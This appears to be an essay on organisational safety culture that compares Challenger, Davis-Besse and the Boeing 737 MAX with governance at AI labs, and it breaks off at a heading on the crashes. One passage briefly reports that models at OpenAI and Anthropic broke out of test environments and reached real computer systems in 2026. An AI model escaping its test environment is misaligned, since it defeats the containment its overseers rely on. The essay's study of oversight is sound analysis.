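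The design prohibited foam loss from the tank, but the tank had shed foam on most of the flights for which NASA had suitable pictures. Managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get photographs of the wing, but mission managers did not pursue the idea and cancelled a request to the military. Later in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe, the same mistake NASA had read about in its own accident report 17 years earlier.

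The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident in a similar way. In August 2001 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warned operators that metal tubes through the lid of some reactors could crack and leak, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its refuelling shutdown in spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then let it run until mid-February.

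In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about as big as a football through more than six inches of steel in a nuclear reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years. There had been warning signs for years. Staff had left acid deposits on the lid at earlier shutdowns, and rust particles had clogged air filters so often that workers changed them every few days.

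The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had, in effect, demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, and that concern about FirstEnergy's costs had influenced the shutdown date. The NRC's chairman rejected this criticism. If the inspector general was right, a regulator can also reverse the burden of proof, so giving the decision to an outside body is not enough.

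### Remedies and what they cost

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. A safety case for Challenger would have had to state the temperatures at which the boosters could fly, which would have made the lack of cold-weather data obvious months before the launch. But safety cases take a lot of work, and the people writing them may set out to confirm what everyone already believes. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe.

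An organisation can also set the burden of proof in advance by listing the evidence that a launch requires and postponing the launch if any is missing. Mulloy's complaint about waiting until April illustrates the drawback, which is that strict requirements will delay some launches that would have gone well. If the requirements are too cautious, the organisation will be tempted to grant exceptions. Managers who want different requirements should therefore have to argue for them before the countdown begins, when less depends on the answer.

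The authority to stop a launch should belong to someone outside the production line, whose pay and promotion do not depend on the schedule. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can keep water out, separates technical approval from responsibility for cost and schedule. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since it set up the programme in 1963, though it lost the uncertified USS Scorpion in 1968. *Reflections on safety* attributes that loss to the lack of certification, but investigators never established why the submarine sank.

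Independent reviewers will also stop some safe launches. Suppose two launches in 100 would end in disaster, and a reviewer stops 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the safe ones. The reviewer will then cause about five and a half unnecessary delays for each disaster prevented. This is worthwhile if a disaster does more harm than those delays, as the loss of a shuttle easily does. But managers see only the delays, so they may eventually replace the reviewer with somebody more agreeable.

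Launch decisions need a formal process for dissent, because silence is easily mistaken for agreement. Boisjoly said nothing when NASA asked for objections at the end of the call, since he felt he had already done all he could. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organisations record every safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure. Kroll and colleagues go further and suggest rewarding "curmudgeons", people who habitually criticise. Written objections take time to answer, and lawyers may discourage them because a court could read them after an accident. A company could at least ask each responsible engineer by name whether to launch, and record the answers.

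The easiest remedy is a "premortem", an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. Before the decision, team members imagine that the project has already failed, and each writes down why. This lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. In a 1989 experiment, people gave more reasons for an event when told to treat it as certain, but a longer list is not necessarily more accurate. A premortem also achieves nothing if managers ignore the list when they decide whether to launch.

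### Who decides at AI labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that describes who may approve the release of a potentially dangerous model. They revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the version of each.

| Company and version | Who assesses the evidence | Who decides | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Internal Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | A board committee on safety and security can reverse it |
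| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who write reports on the model's abilities and safeguards | Chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" | The board and a separate trust see the decision before the company proceeds |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff who write a safety case | A corporate governance body, such as an internal safety council | None outside the company |

All three procedures require written evidence, which is an advantage over the Challenger call. But the people who decide are also responsible for the company's commercial success. In 2024 Anthropic gave the role of responsible scaling officer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the EU's code of practice for these models, by contrast, companies should separate managing risks from overseeing them.

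OpenAI's board committee comes closest to giving people outside the production line the authority to stop a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a university professor, and Altman left the committee in September 2024. Outsiders cannot tell how often it has used this power, because Kolter has declined to say whether it has ever stopped a release. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

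### Are AI labs drifting?

Barkett and colleagues studied the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identify four mechanisms behind the normalisation of deviance and argue that all four are at work in AI labs. The documented facts support some of these claims better than others.

#### Production pressure

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that the company and OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about safety, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI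 development*.

Labs sometimes resist production pressure. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a model in September 2026 after its researchers objected, and that a spokeswoman said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Production pressure at the labs is well documented, but Barkett and colleagues go too far in claiming that the burden of proof has shifted just as it did at NASA.

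#### False assurance from past success

Barkett and colleagues argue that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. This is plausible. A lab that treated past releases as evidence that the next one is safe would be on even weaker ground than NASA was, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. But Barkett and colleagues cite no release that a lab approved on these grounds.

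The labs have so far responded to their best-known near misses more cautiously than NASA's managers, who kept flying after the first burnt ring. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, the Associated Press reported. But normalisation develops over time, so the labs' response to repeated escapes will be a better test.

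#### Structural secrecy

In a large organisation, information about a danger can fail to reach the people who decide just because work is divided among many teams and levels, as in Mulloy's phone call to Aldrich. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter.

Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on safety researchers who resigned because they thought their companies put products ahead of safety. These resignations are weak evidence of structural secrecy. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI's leaders had other priorities, not that they hadn't heard his concerns. Mikita Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member before OpenAI dismissed him. In such cases leaders knew about the concern and disagreed, which a better reporting channel would not change.

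#### Loss of independent oversight

Barkett and colleagues consider this the most advanced of the four. They are right that labs largely write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks. But "erosion" is a poor description, because AI labs never had a strong regulator to lose. Laws such as California's SB 53 have added some oversight since 2025. A lack of oversight is also dangerous, but it means the labs had no firm outside standard to drift from.

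The paper acknowledges that its evidence fits normalisation without proving it, and that the same facts could show companies learning under difficult conditions. Its three cases are all famous disasters, so they cannot show how often drift ends in one. The paper also suggests a useful way to distinguish learning from slipping standards. A company that is learning would change its safety policy after new information about safety, while one whose standards are slipping would change it in response to competition.

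### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is a good case for this test. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the 2026 revision removed the commitment to pause independently.

Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped,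 and that one company alone could not achieve some of the security its old policy would have required.

Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. It also said it would delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

Some of these reasons, such as the unclear tests, concern safety, but the main one is competition, which suggests slipping standards by Barkett and colleagues' criterion. The change also moved the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop unless adequate safeguards were in place, while under the new one it can continue unless its own leaders conclude that the danger is serious and that the company is ahead. Unclear test results, previously a reason for caution, now make it harder to establish that the danger is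 serious enough to stop.

However, the change differs from normalisation in that Anthropic announced its new standard and argued for it, whereas NASA's managers barely noticed how far theirs had moved. This looks more like a deliberate calculation, though not an amoral one, since the company claims, perhaps correctly, that everyone would be less safe if it paused alone. A promise that a company does not intend to keep is also worse than no promise, because outsiders may rely on it.

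But the episode shows that a voluntary promise is a weak form of stop authority. Anthropic removed the promise when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company, which is the situation it was meant for. The company later delayed training a model by at least six weeks, so it can still wait without such a promise, but nobody outside could have forced it to.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

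In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped organise the statement, described the signers as a rare coalition. At least 80 people had signed at the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of such AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed it up. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading without agreeing on what a safe company would do.

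Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but it had answered similar criticism before. In September, a spokesperson pointed out that the company had called for regulation for several years, the Los Angeles Times reported. Around the same time, Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to the Associated Press.

Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but hardly "quietly", since it published the new policy and Kaplan explained it to a magazine. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety also alleges that the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. In 2024 Anthropic did ask for a California bill to be changed in ways that would have reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred, but in 2025 it publicly supported another California bill, SB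 53.

The accusation that Anthropic is racing has the most support, because it rests partly on what the company told investors. In its share prospectus, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps to build the next, which could give the company a competitive advantage. Claude reportedly wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, contrasted this pitch to investors with the company's public warnings that such systems could escape human control.

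Anthropic can reply, as it did about the pause, that others would build the same systems with less care. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different criticism in September. She told the Associated Press, in an article that the Los Angeles Times carried, that talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers, such as military uses of AI that already kill people. If a board worries only about the largest catastrophe, it could approve a launch that causes a smaller catastrophe.

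## Measuring a safety culture

Staff may gradually come to accept a danger without noticing, so a board needs some way to examine the safety culture before an accident happens. Assessors have five main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Climate survey | Differences between teams, sites and ranks, and changes over time | People who don't answer, and assumptions nobody thinks to question |
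| Interviews | The reasons behind an opinion, and problems the assessor hadn't thought of | Anything people are afraid to tell a stranger |
| Observation | Who speaks in a meeting, and what happens after someone objects | Ordinary behaviour, if people act differently when watched |
| Document review | Who has authority, what the rules are and what bonuses reward | Whether anybody follows the documents |
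| Behavioural traces, meaning records that the work itself leaves behind | Numbers of reports, response times, overdue repairs | Concerns that nobody wrote down |

Behavioural traces, such as safety reports, are harder to fake than opinions but easy to misread. Suppose a company's design department files 40 safety reports in a year, and managers resolve 30 of them within a month. The testing department, which is the same size, files four, and managers resolve all four. Testing staff may have given up reporting, even though managers resolved every report they filed. An assessor can check by comparing the reports with failures that computers log automatically. If the logs show 50 failures in each department, and each report concerns a different one, design staff reported 80 per cent of their failures and testing staff 8 per cent.

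### What a survey can miss

Suppose an AI lab asks its 1,000 employees whether they feel free to raise safety concerns. Of the 600 who answer, 540 (90 per cent) say yes and 60 say no. The lab still does not know whether the other 400 feel free to raise concerns.

| Share of the 400 silent employees who feel free to speak | Share of the whole company |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| 45%, half the rate among those who answered | 72% |
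| 90%, the same rate | 90% |
| All | 94% |

The true share is between 54 and 94 per cent, even if everyone who answered was honest. Surveying more people at the same response rate would not narrow this range. The lab has to persuade more staff to answer, or find out why the others don't. Some will have been busy or on leave, but those who distrust management may not have answered because they doubt that the survey is anonymous.

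An average can also hide the answers that matter most. If all 1,000 employees answered and only the 20 who test models before launch were afraid to speak up, 98 per cent of the answers would still be favourable. Publishing separate results for such a small team could reveal who said what, so an outside interviewer may learn more from that team than a questionnaire would show.

The National Academies consider the numbers the least important part of assessing a culture, and think surveys are mainly useful for starting conversations. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, some air traffic control organisations follow their surveys with workshops, where controllers, engineers and managers discuss the results in separate groups. These discussions can clear up misunderstandings and produce ideas for improvement. The whole process usually takes six months to a year.

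### Do surveys predict accidents?

A safety climate survey is more useful if low scores come before accidents rather than only follow them. Many researchers had compared scores with injuries from the months or years before the survey and treated any link as an effect of the climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues, separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards.

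| What came first | What came afterwards | Correlation | Number of results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Climate score of a group or organisation | −0.29 | 10 |
| Climate score of a group or organisation | Injuries | −0.24 | 11 |
| Injuries | Individual employees' own view of the climate | −0.16 | 32 |

A correlation of −0.24 means that a better safety climate tends to go with fewer injuries, but the link is too weak to identify dangerous workplaces reliably. It is about as strong as the link between conscientiousness and safe behaviour.

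Safety climate scores predict later injuries, and injuries predict later scores very slightly better. People who see a colleague hurt probably think less of their employer's safety efforts. A good score may therefore reflect a lucky year without injuries, which is a problem for anyone assessing a major hazard. The order of events also doesn't prove cause and effect, because poor maintenance could injure people both before and after a survey and lower the score in between.

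The best predictor of later injuries was how committed to safety employees thought their managers were, with a correlation of −0.30. Questions about safety reporting did equally well, but in only three results. Managers' perceived commitment was also the only predictor that held fairly consistently across workplaces. Results for climate as a whole varied so much that in some workplaces a good score might predict nothing. An assessor with room for only a few questions should therefore ask how committed managers are to safety.

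Survey scores predicted injuries less well as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Studies that surveyed workers first and counted injuries afterward covered about nine months on average, so a score from two years ago may be of little use. Some questionnaires also asked how dangerous the job was. Roofers and firefighters can truthfully call their work dangerous even if their employer takes every precaution, and such questions made the link between earlier injuries and safety climate look stronger than it was.

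The injury counts are unreliable too. Beus and colleagues cite an official American audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. If people report more of their injuries where the climate is good, the true link between climate and injuries is stronger than the measured one.

None of this shows that surveys predict catastrophes. The correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.08 in studies that counted only injuries serious enough for the official American records, and −0.26 in studies that included minor ones. The −0.08 figure is based on only two results, so the difference may be chance.

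### Too few catastrophes to test against

Disasters are too rare to be a practical test of a culture survey. Suppose 100 plants with high scores each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster every year, and 100 plants with low scores each have a 0.2 per cent chance. Over 20 years, researchers should expect two disasters among the high-scoring plants and four among the low-scoring ones, but there is a 27 per cent chance that the high-scoring plants will have at least as many as the low-scoring ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would have to follow all 200 plants for more than 200 years.

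A plant's culture changes over time as its owners, managers and equipment change, and a disaster at one plant changes how people at all the others answer safety culture surveys. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023) warns that organisations may be unable to show a clear link between their culture and safety outcomes. This is even harder for AI labs, because there are only a handful of them and none has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind their leaders fear.

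Researchers can test a survey against events that are more frequent than catastrophes, such as near misses, failed alarms and overdue inspections. They then have to use what is known about the causes of accidents to argue that these events make a catastrophe more likely. No single method is conclusive, so a serious assessment combines several and looks for where they disagree.

### The 2024 expert panel on Boeing

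After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of safety culture at Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose the experts, including the psychologist in charge of NASA's safety culture programme. They worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and published 27 findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024).

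The panel looked especially closely at more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs, inspect parts and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they must do this work independently of the company.

#### Methods

The panel obtained more than 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed over 100 procedures and policies. It also examined seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA for at least an hour each. The Boeing interviewees came from six sites and ranged from production workers to senior executives and a board member.

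The panel put the burden of proof on Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety. NASA's managers had reversed that burden on the night before the Challenger launch.

#### The gap between management and staff

An assessor who read only Boeing's documents might have been satisfied. In 2020 the FAA had accepted that the company's commercial aeroplane business had a proper safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling hazards. The panel agreed that the written procedures followed international and FAA standards.

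But many employees could not explain the system or its purpose, and people in all kinds of jobs doubted that it would last. The panel described a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and the rest of the company. Boeing's leaders had told everyone to "seek, speak and listen", but the panel saw them encourage speaking and pay little or no attention to seeking and listening.

The gap was clearest in how people reported problems. Boeing's preferred channel was an online portal called Speak Up. Employees didn't trust its anonymity, were confused about which of several systems to use, and preferred to tell their manager. Managers did not consistently enter these concerns into the safety management system, so a count of the entries would have missed many concerns. Employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. In some cases, a manager who decided people's pay and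 promotion could also investigate a report from the same chain of command.

Boeing counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not measure what they had learned. The panel also asked Boeing for data on whether the company's efforts to protect the independence of staff doing FAA work had succeeded, but Boeing provided none.

The documents did provide some evidence of Boeing's priorities. Product safety contributed only 5 of the 116 points in the company score used to calculate Boeing's annual bonuses for 2022. In August 2023, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The new wording no longer makes clear which should come first when safety conflicts with a deadline, though the change need not mean that safety had become less important.

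#### What the panel could not establish

The panel also found improvements. Boeing had reorganised the staff who work on the FAA's behalf so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with them, although they could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Its safety training had become more practical, and a programme in which employees taught their colleagues about safety was working well.

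The panel acknowledged its methods were mainly qualitative. It wrote of "many" employees or "a majority" without publishing how many interviewees held each view, so readers can't tell how wide the gap was. Boeing arranged the interviews, and some interviewees said its legal department had briefed them beforehand. The panel studied no other manufacturer, so it is hard to know whether Boeing was unusual.

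A survey can supply some of the missing numbers. In an independent survey that Boeing supported, nearly 25 per cent of the employees doing certification work for the FAA feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns, Broderick reported in *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees*. But many felt less pressure than in the past.

In its statement on the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone. One recommendation was that Boeing hire outside professionals to assess its culture regularly.

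### The regulator assesses itself

A regulator's culture can contribute to a disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that the culture of Japan's main nuclear regulator was partly to blame for the failures around the 2011 Fukushima accident. In the United States, Congress requires the FAA to assess the safety culture of its aviation safety staff every year. The requirement followed an earlier survey and complaints about how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. The National Academies quote one FAA engineer who said junior staff could give opinions when asked but otherwise had to "sit down and shut up". According to FlightGlobal, the FAA admitted that it had "work to do".

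For its 2022 survey, the FAA used a general questionnaire about organisational culture, with a few questions on safety added. Only 30 per cent of staff responded. Some found it long and couldn't see how it related to their work. Those who answered saw the organisation as more passive and defensive than senior managers wanted it to be.

In 2023 the FAA switched to survey questions about safety. It wrote more than 80 but gave each person a random 20, which took less than eight minutes on average. An outside organisation ran the survey to protect anonymity. The response rate rose to 37 per cent. FAA officials told the National Academies that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. The weaker areas were explaining leaders' decisions, sharing lessons and making senior leaders more visible as role models.

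The officials' conclusion may be right, but 63 per cent of the staff had not answered. If 90 per cent of respondents had said they felt free to speak, the true share among all staff could be between 33 and 96 per cent. The US nuclear regulator gets responses from at least 70 per cent of its staff. A 70 per cent response rate would narrow the range to between 63 and 93 per cent.

In the Boeing panel's interviews, FAA employees described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's own oversight staff without consulting them. People can feel free to speak and still have no influence on the decision, so a survey should ask about both.

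A survey also achieves little unless managers act on it. In *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, written for the FAA, Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026) found that many attempts to change a safety culture fail because they do not use evidence-based strategies.

### What the EU code asks of AI labs

The most detailed official description of a good safety culture at an AI lab is Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published its *Safety & Security Chapter* in 2025. The chapter applies to companies with the most advanced models and concerns "systemic risks", large-scale harms such as AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control over a model.

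#### Four separate responsibilities

Companies that sign the code agree to define who is responsible for these risks at every level. The Commission will presume that a large company has done so if it divides the work like this:

| Responsibility | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership, meaning day-to-day management of the risks | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as the heads of research or product |
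| Support and monitoring | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance, meaning checks on whether the whole system works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The head of research must take responsibility for safety, but at least one other executive must also judge whether the research is safe. Boards must check that everyone with these responsibilities has enough staff, money, information and computing power. After leaving OpenAI, Jan Leike complained that his safety team had struggled to get computing power.

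#### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

Signatories also agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code gives seven examples of what would indicate one, and an assessor could look for evidence of each.

| Indicator in the code | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff | Whether staff know what would stop a launch |
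| People can challenge decisions about risk | Written objections, and whether any changed a decision |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Pay and promotion of people who argued for delays |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Response rates, and differences between teams |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | The share of known failures that staff reported, and how long repairs took |
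| The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year | Whether staff remember what it covers |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about these risks | Later pay, duties and departures of people who raised concerns |

The indicators are sensible but weak as a test. The code lists them as examples joined by "and/or", so a company can promote a healthy culture in other ways. The code also sets no minimum score or response rate, so a lab could cite a survey in which 90 per cent of respondents felt comfortable raising concerns even if only a tenth of its staff had answered.

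### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the companies that have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as Joana Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

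Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. The code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply, while a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to show it by other means. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

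These powers enforce the Act, which requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act does not separately require a healthy risk culture, so a survey showing that half of a lab's staff were afraid to speak up would not by itself justify a fine. Such a survey could still give officials a reason to investigate whether the lab was assessing its risks properly. Signatories must record their key decisions about risk, and officials can ask to see those records.

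The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients.

The AI Office may lack the staff to go much deeper. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its unit for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit. A panel of 60 independent scientists also supports enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But people who are good at testing models may have no experience interviewing staff about whether they fear their managers.

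### Scoring what labs have published

Outsiders usually have to judge a lab by its published safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Risk culture was one of six topics under governance, where the median was 20 per cent. A company that matched the best commitment among the 12 companies on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent.

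Governance scores were lowest for independent checks. More than half of the companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Frameworks also often left unclear who would make the final decision and used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken a commitment.

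Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match what companies do, and that their scores reward having a commitment, however good or bad it is. Anthropic, for example, scored 75 per cent for describing a chief risk role in detail. But it had given its similar post, responsible scaling officer, to its chief science officer, which looks like the combination that the EU code tells companies to avoid. Frameworks can also change soon after being scored, as Anthropic's did in February 2026 when the company dropped its promise to pause independently.

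Low scores don't prove that a lab is careless either. It may take precautions that it hasn't written down or that it keeps secret for security reasons. But if it hasn't publicly promised to take them, outsiders can't hold it to them when they become expensive.

### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, and governance and accountability. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In governance and accountability, the best grade was a B, and four companies got an F.

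The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Outsiders can reliably compare promises over time because old versions remain available.

The grades rest on public information and what companies told the institute. NDTV reports in *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Their low grades may partly reflect missing answers, much as employees who don't respond distort a survey. Mistral objected that the index does not suit companies like itself that let users download and modify their models. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its choice of criteria reflects a view about which dangers matter, although the outside reviewers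 assign the grades.

A C+ therefore reflects disclosure and policy as much as safety. A prospective employee cannot learn from it whether engineers find it easier to stop a launch at Anthropic than at Meta.

Someone with access to a lab can check whether it keeps a published promise. Suppose a framework promises that safety staff can object before any launch. An assessor could look at the last ten launches and see whether executives set each launch date before or after the test results arrived. If the date came first for eight of the launches, objections probably had little chance of changing it. The assessor should then ask the people who ran the tests, without their managers present, whether they had wanted more time. If the records show no objections to any of the ten launches but several testers say they had doubts, the lab is not keeping the promise in practice.

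## What outsiders must check

An organisation can assess its own safety culture but cannot certify it to outsiders. Its internal assessors were hired in the same way as the people they assess, earn the same bonuses and have grown used to the same shortcuts, so they may miss problems. If they do find problems, the managers who set their pay may not want to hear about them. Careful and careless companies can both publish favourable reports on themselves, so readers cannot use those reports to tell them apart.

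Outside checkers differ in when they act, what they can force a company to do and how they tend to fail.

| Checker | When it acts | What it can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Before and during operation | Refuse a licence, order changes, impose fines | Relies on the company's experts, or wants the industry to grow |
| Industry body | During operation | Inspect members, shame them, expel them | Protects members and keeps its findings secret |
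| Accident investigator | After an accident | Obtain evidence and publish the causes | Arrives late and cannot order repairs |
| Auditor | On agreed dates | Refuse to confirm the company's claims | Depends on the company for fees and access |
| Insurer | When a policy begins or renews | Raise the price or refuse cover | Ignores losses above the policy limit |

Insurers can be strict inspectors. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered, because it had to pay when one exploded. But an insurer has little reason to care about damage it won't have to pay for. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000, the policy pays at most 500, and a precaution costing 20 would lower the risk from 2 to 1 per cent. The precaution would save society 100 on average but save the insurer only 5, so the insurer would not insist on it.

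### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, an airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing could design a new aircraft or put new engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967. It chose new engines in 2011, after American Airlines, a loyal customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Barkett and colleagues note that changing the engines was faster and cheaper, and let Boeing certify the new model, the 737 MAX, as a variant of the existing 737, so airlines could avoid costly simulator training for pilots. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training, according to a 2020 report by congressional investigators.

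#### The flight-control software

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. At first MCAS was meant to act only in rare manoeuvres and could tilt the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 engineers extended it to slow flight and let it tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it acted, which it could do repeatedly. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

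Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds and called the outcome catastrophic. The company nevertheless asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

#### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Under older rules these employees reported directly to the FAA, but from 2009 Boeing's managers supervised those at Boeing. The US transportation department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the Boeing employees were handling 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

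The inspector general also found that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the stronger version of MCAS. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. According to the congressional report, some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the ten-second test and did not tell the agency about it. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

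FAA managers overruled their own engineers too. Several specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, which debris from a broken engine could cut. Boeing objected to the redesign, and the managers sided with the company. Neither crash involved those cables, so the dispute is evidence of how the agency treated Boeing, but not of what caused the accidents.

#### The crashes

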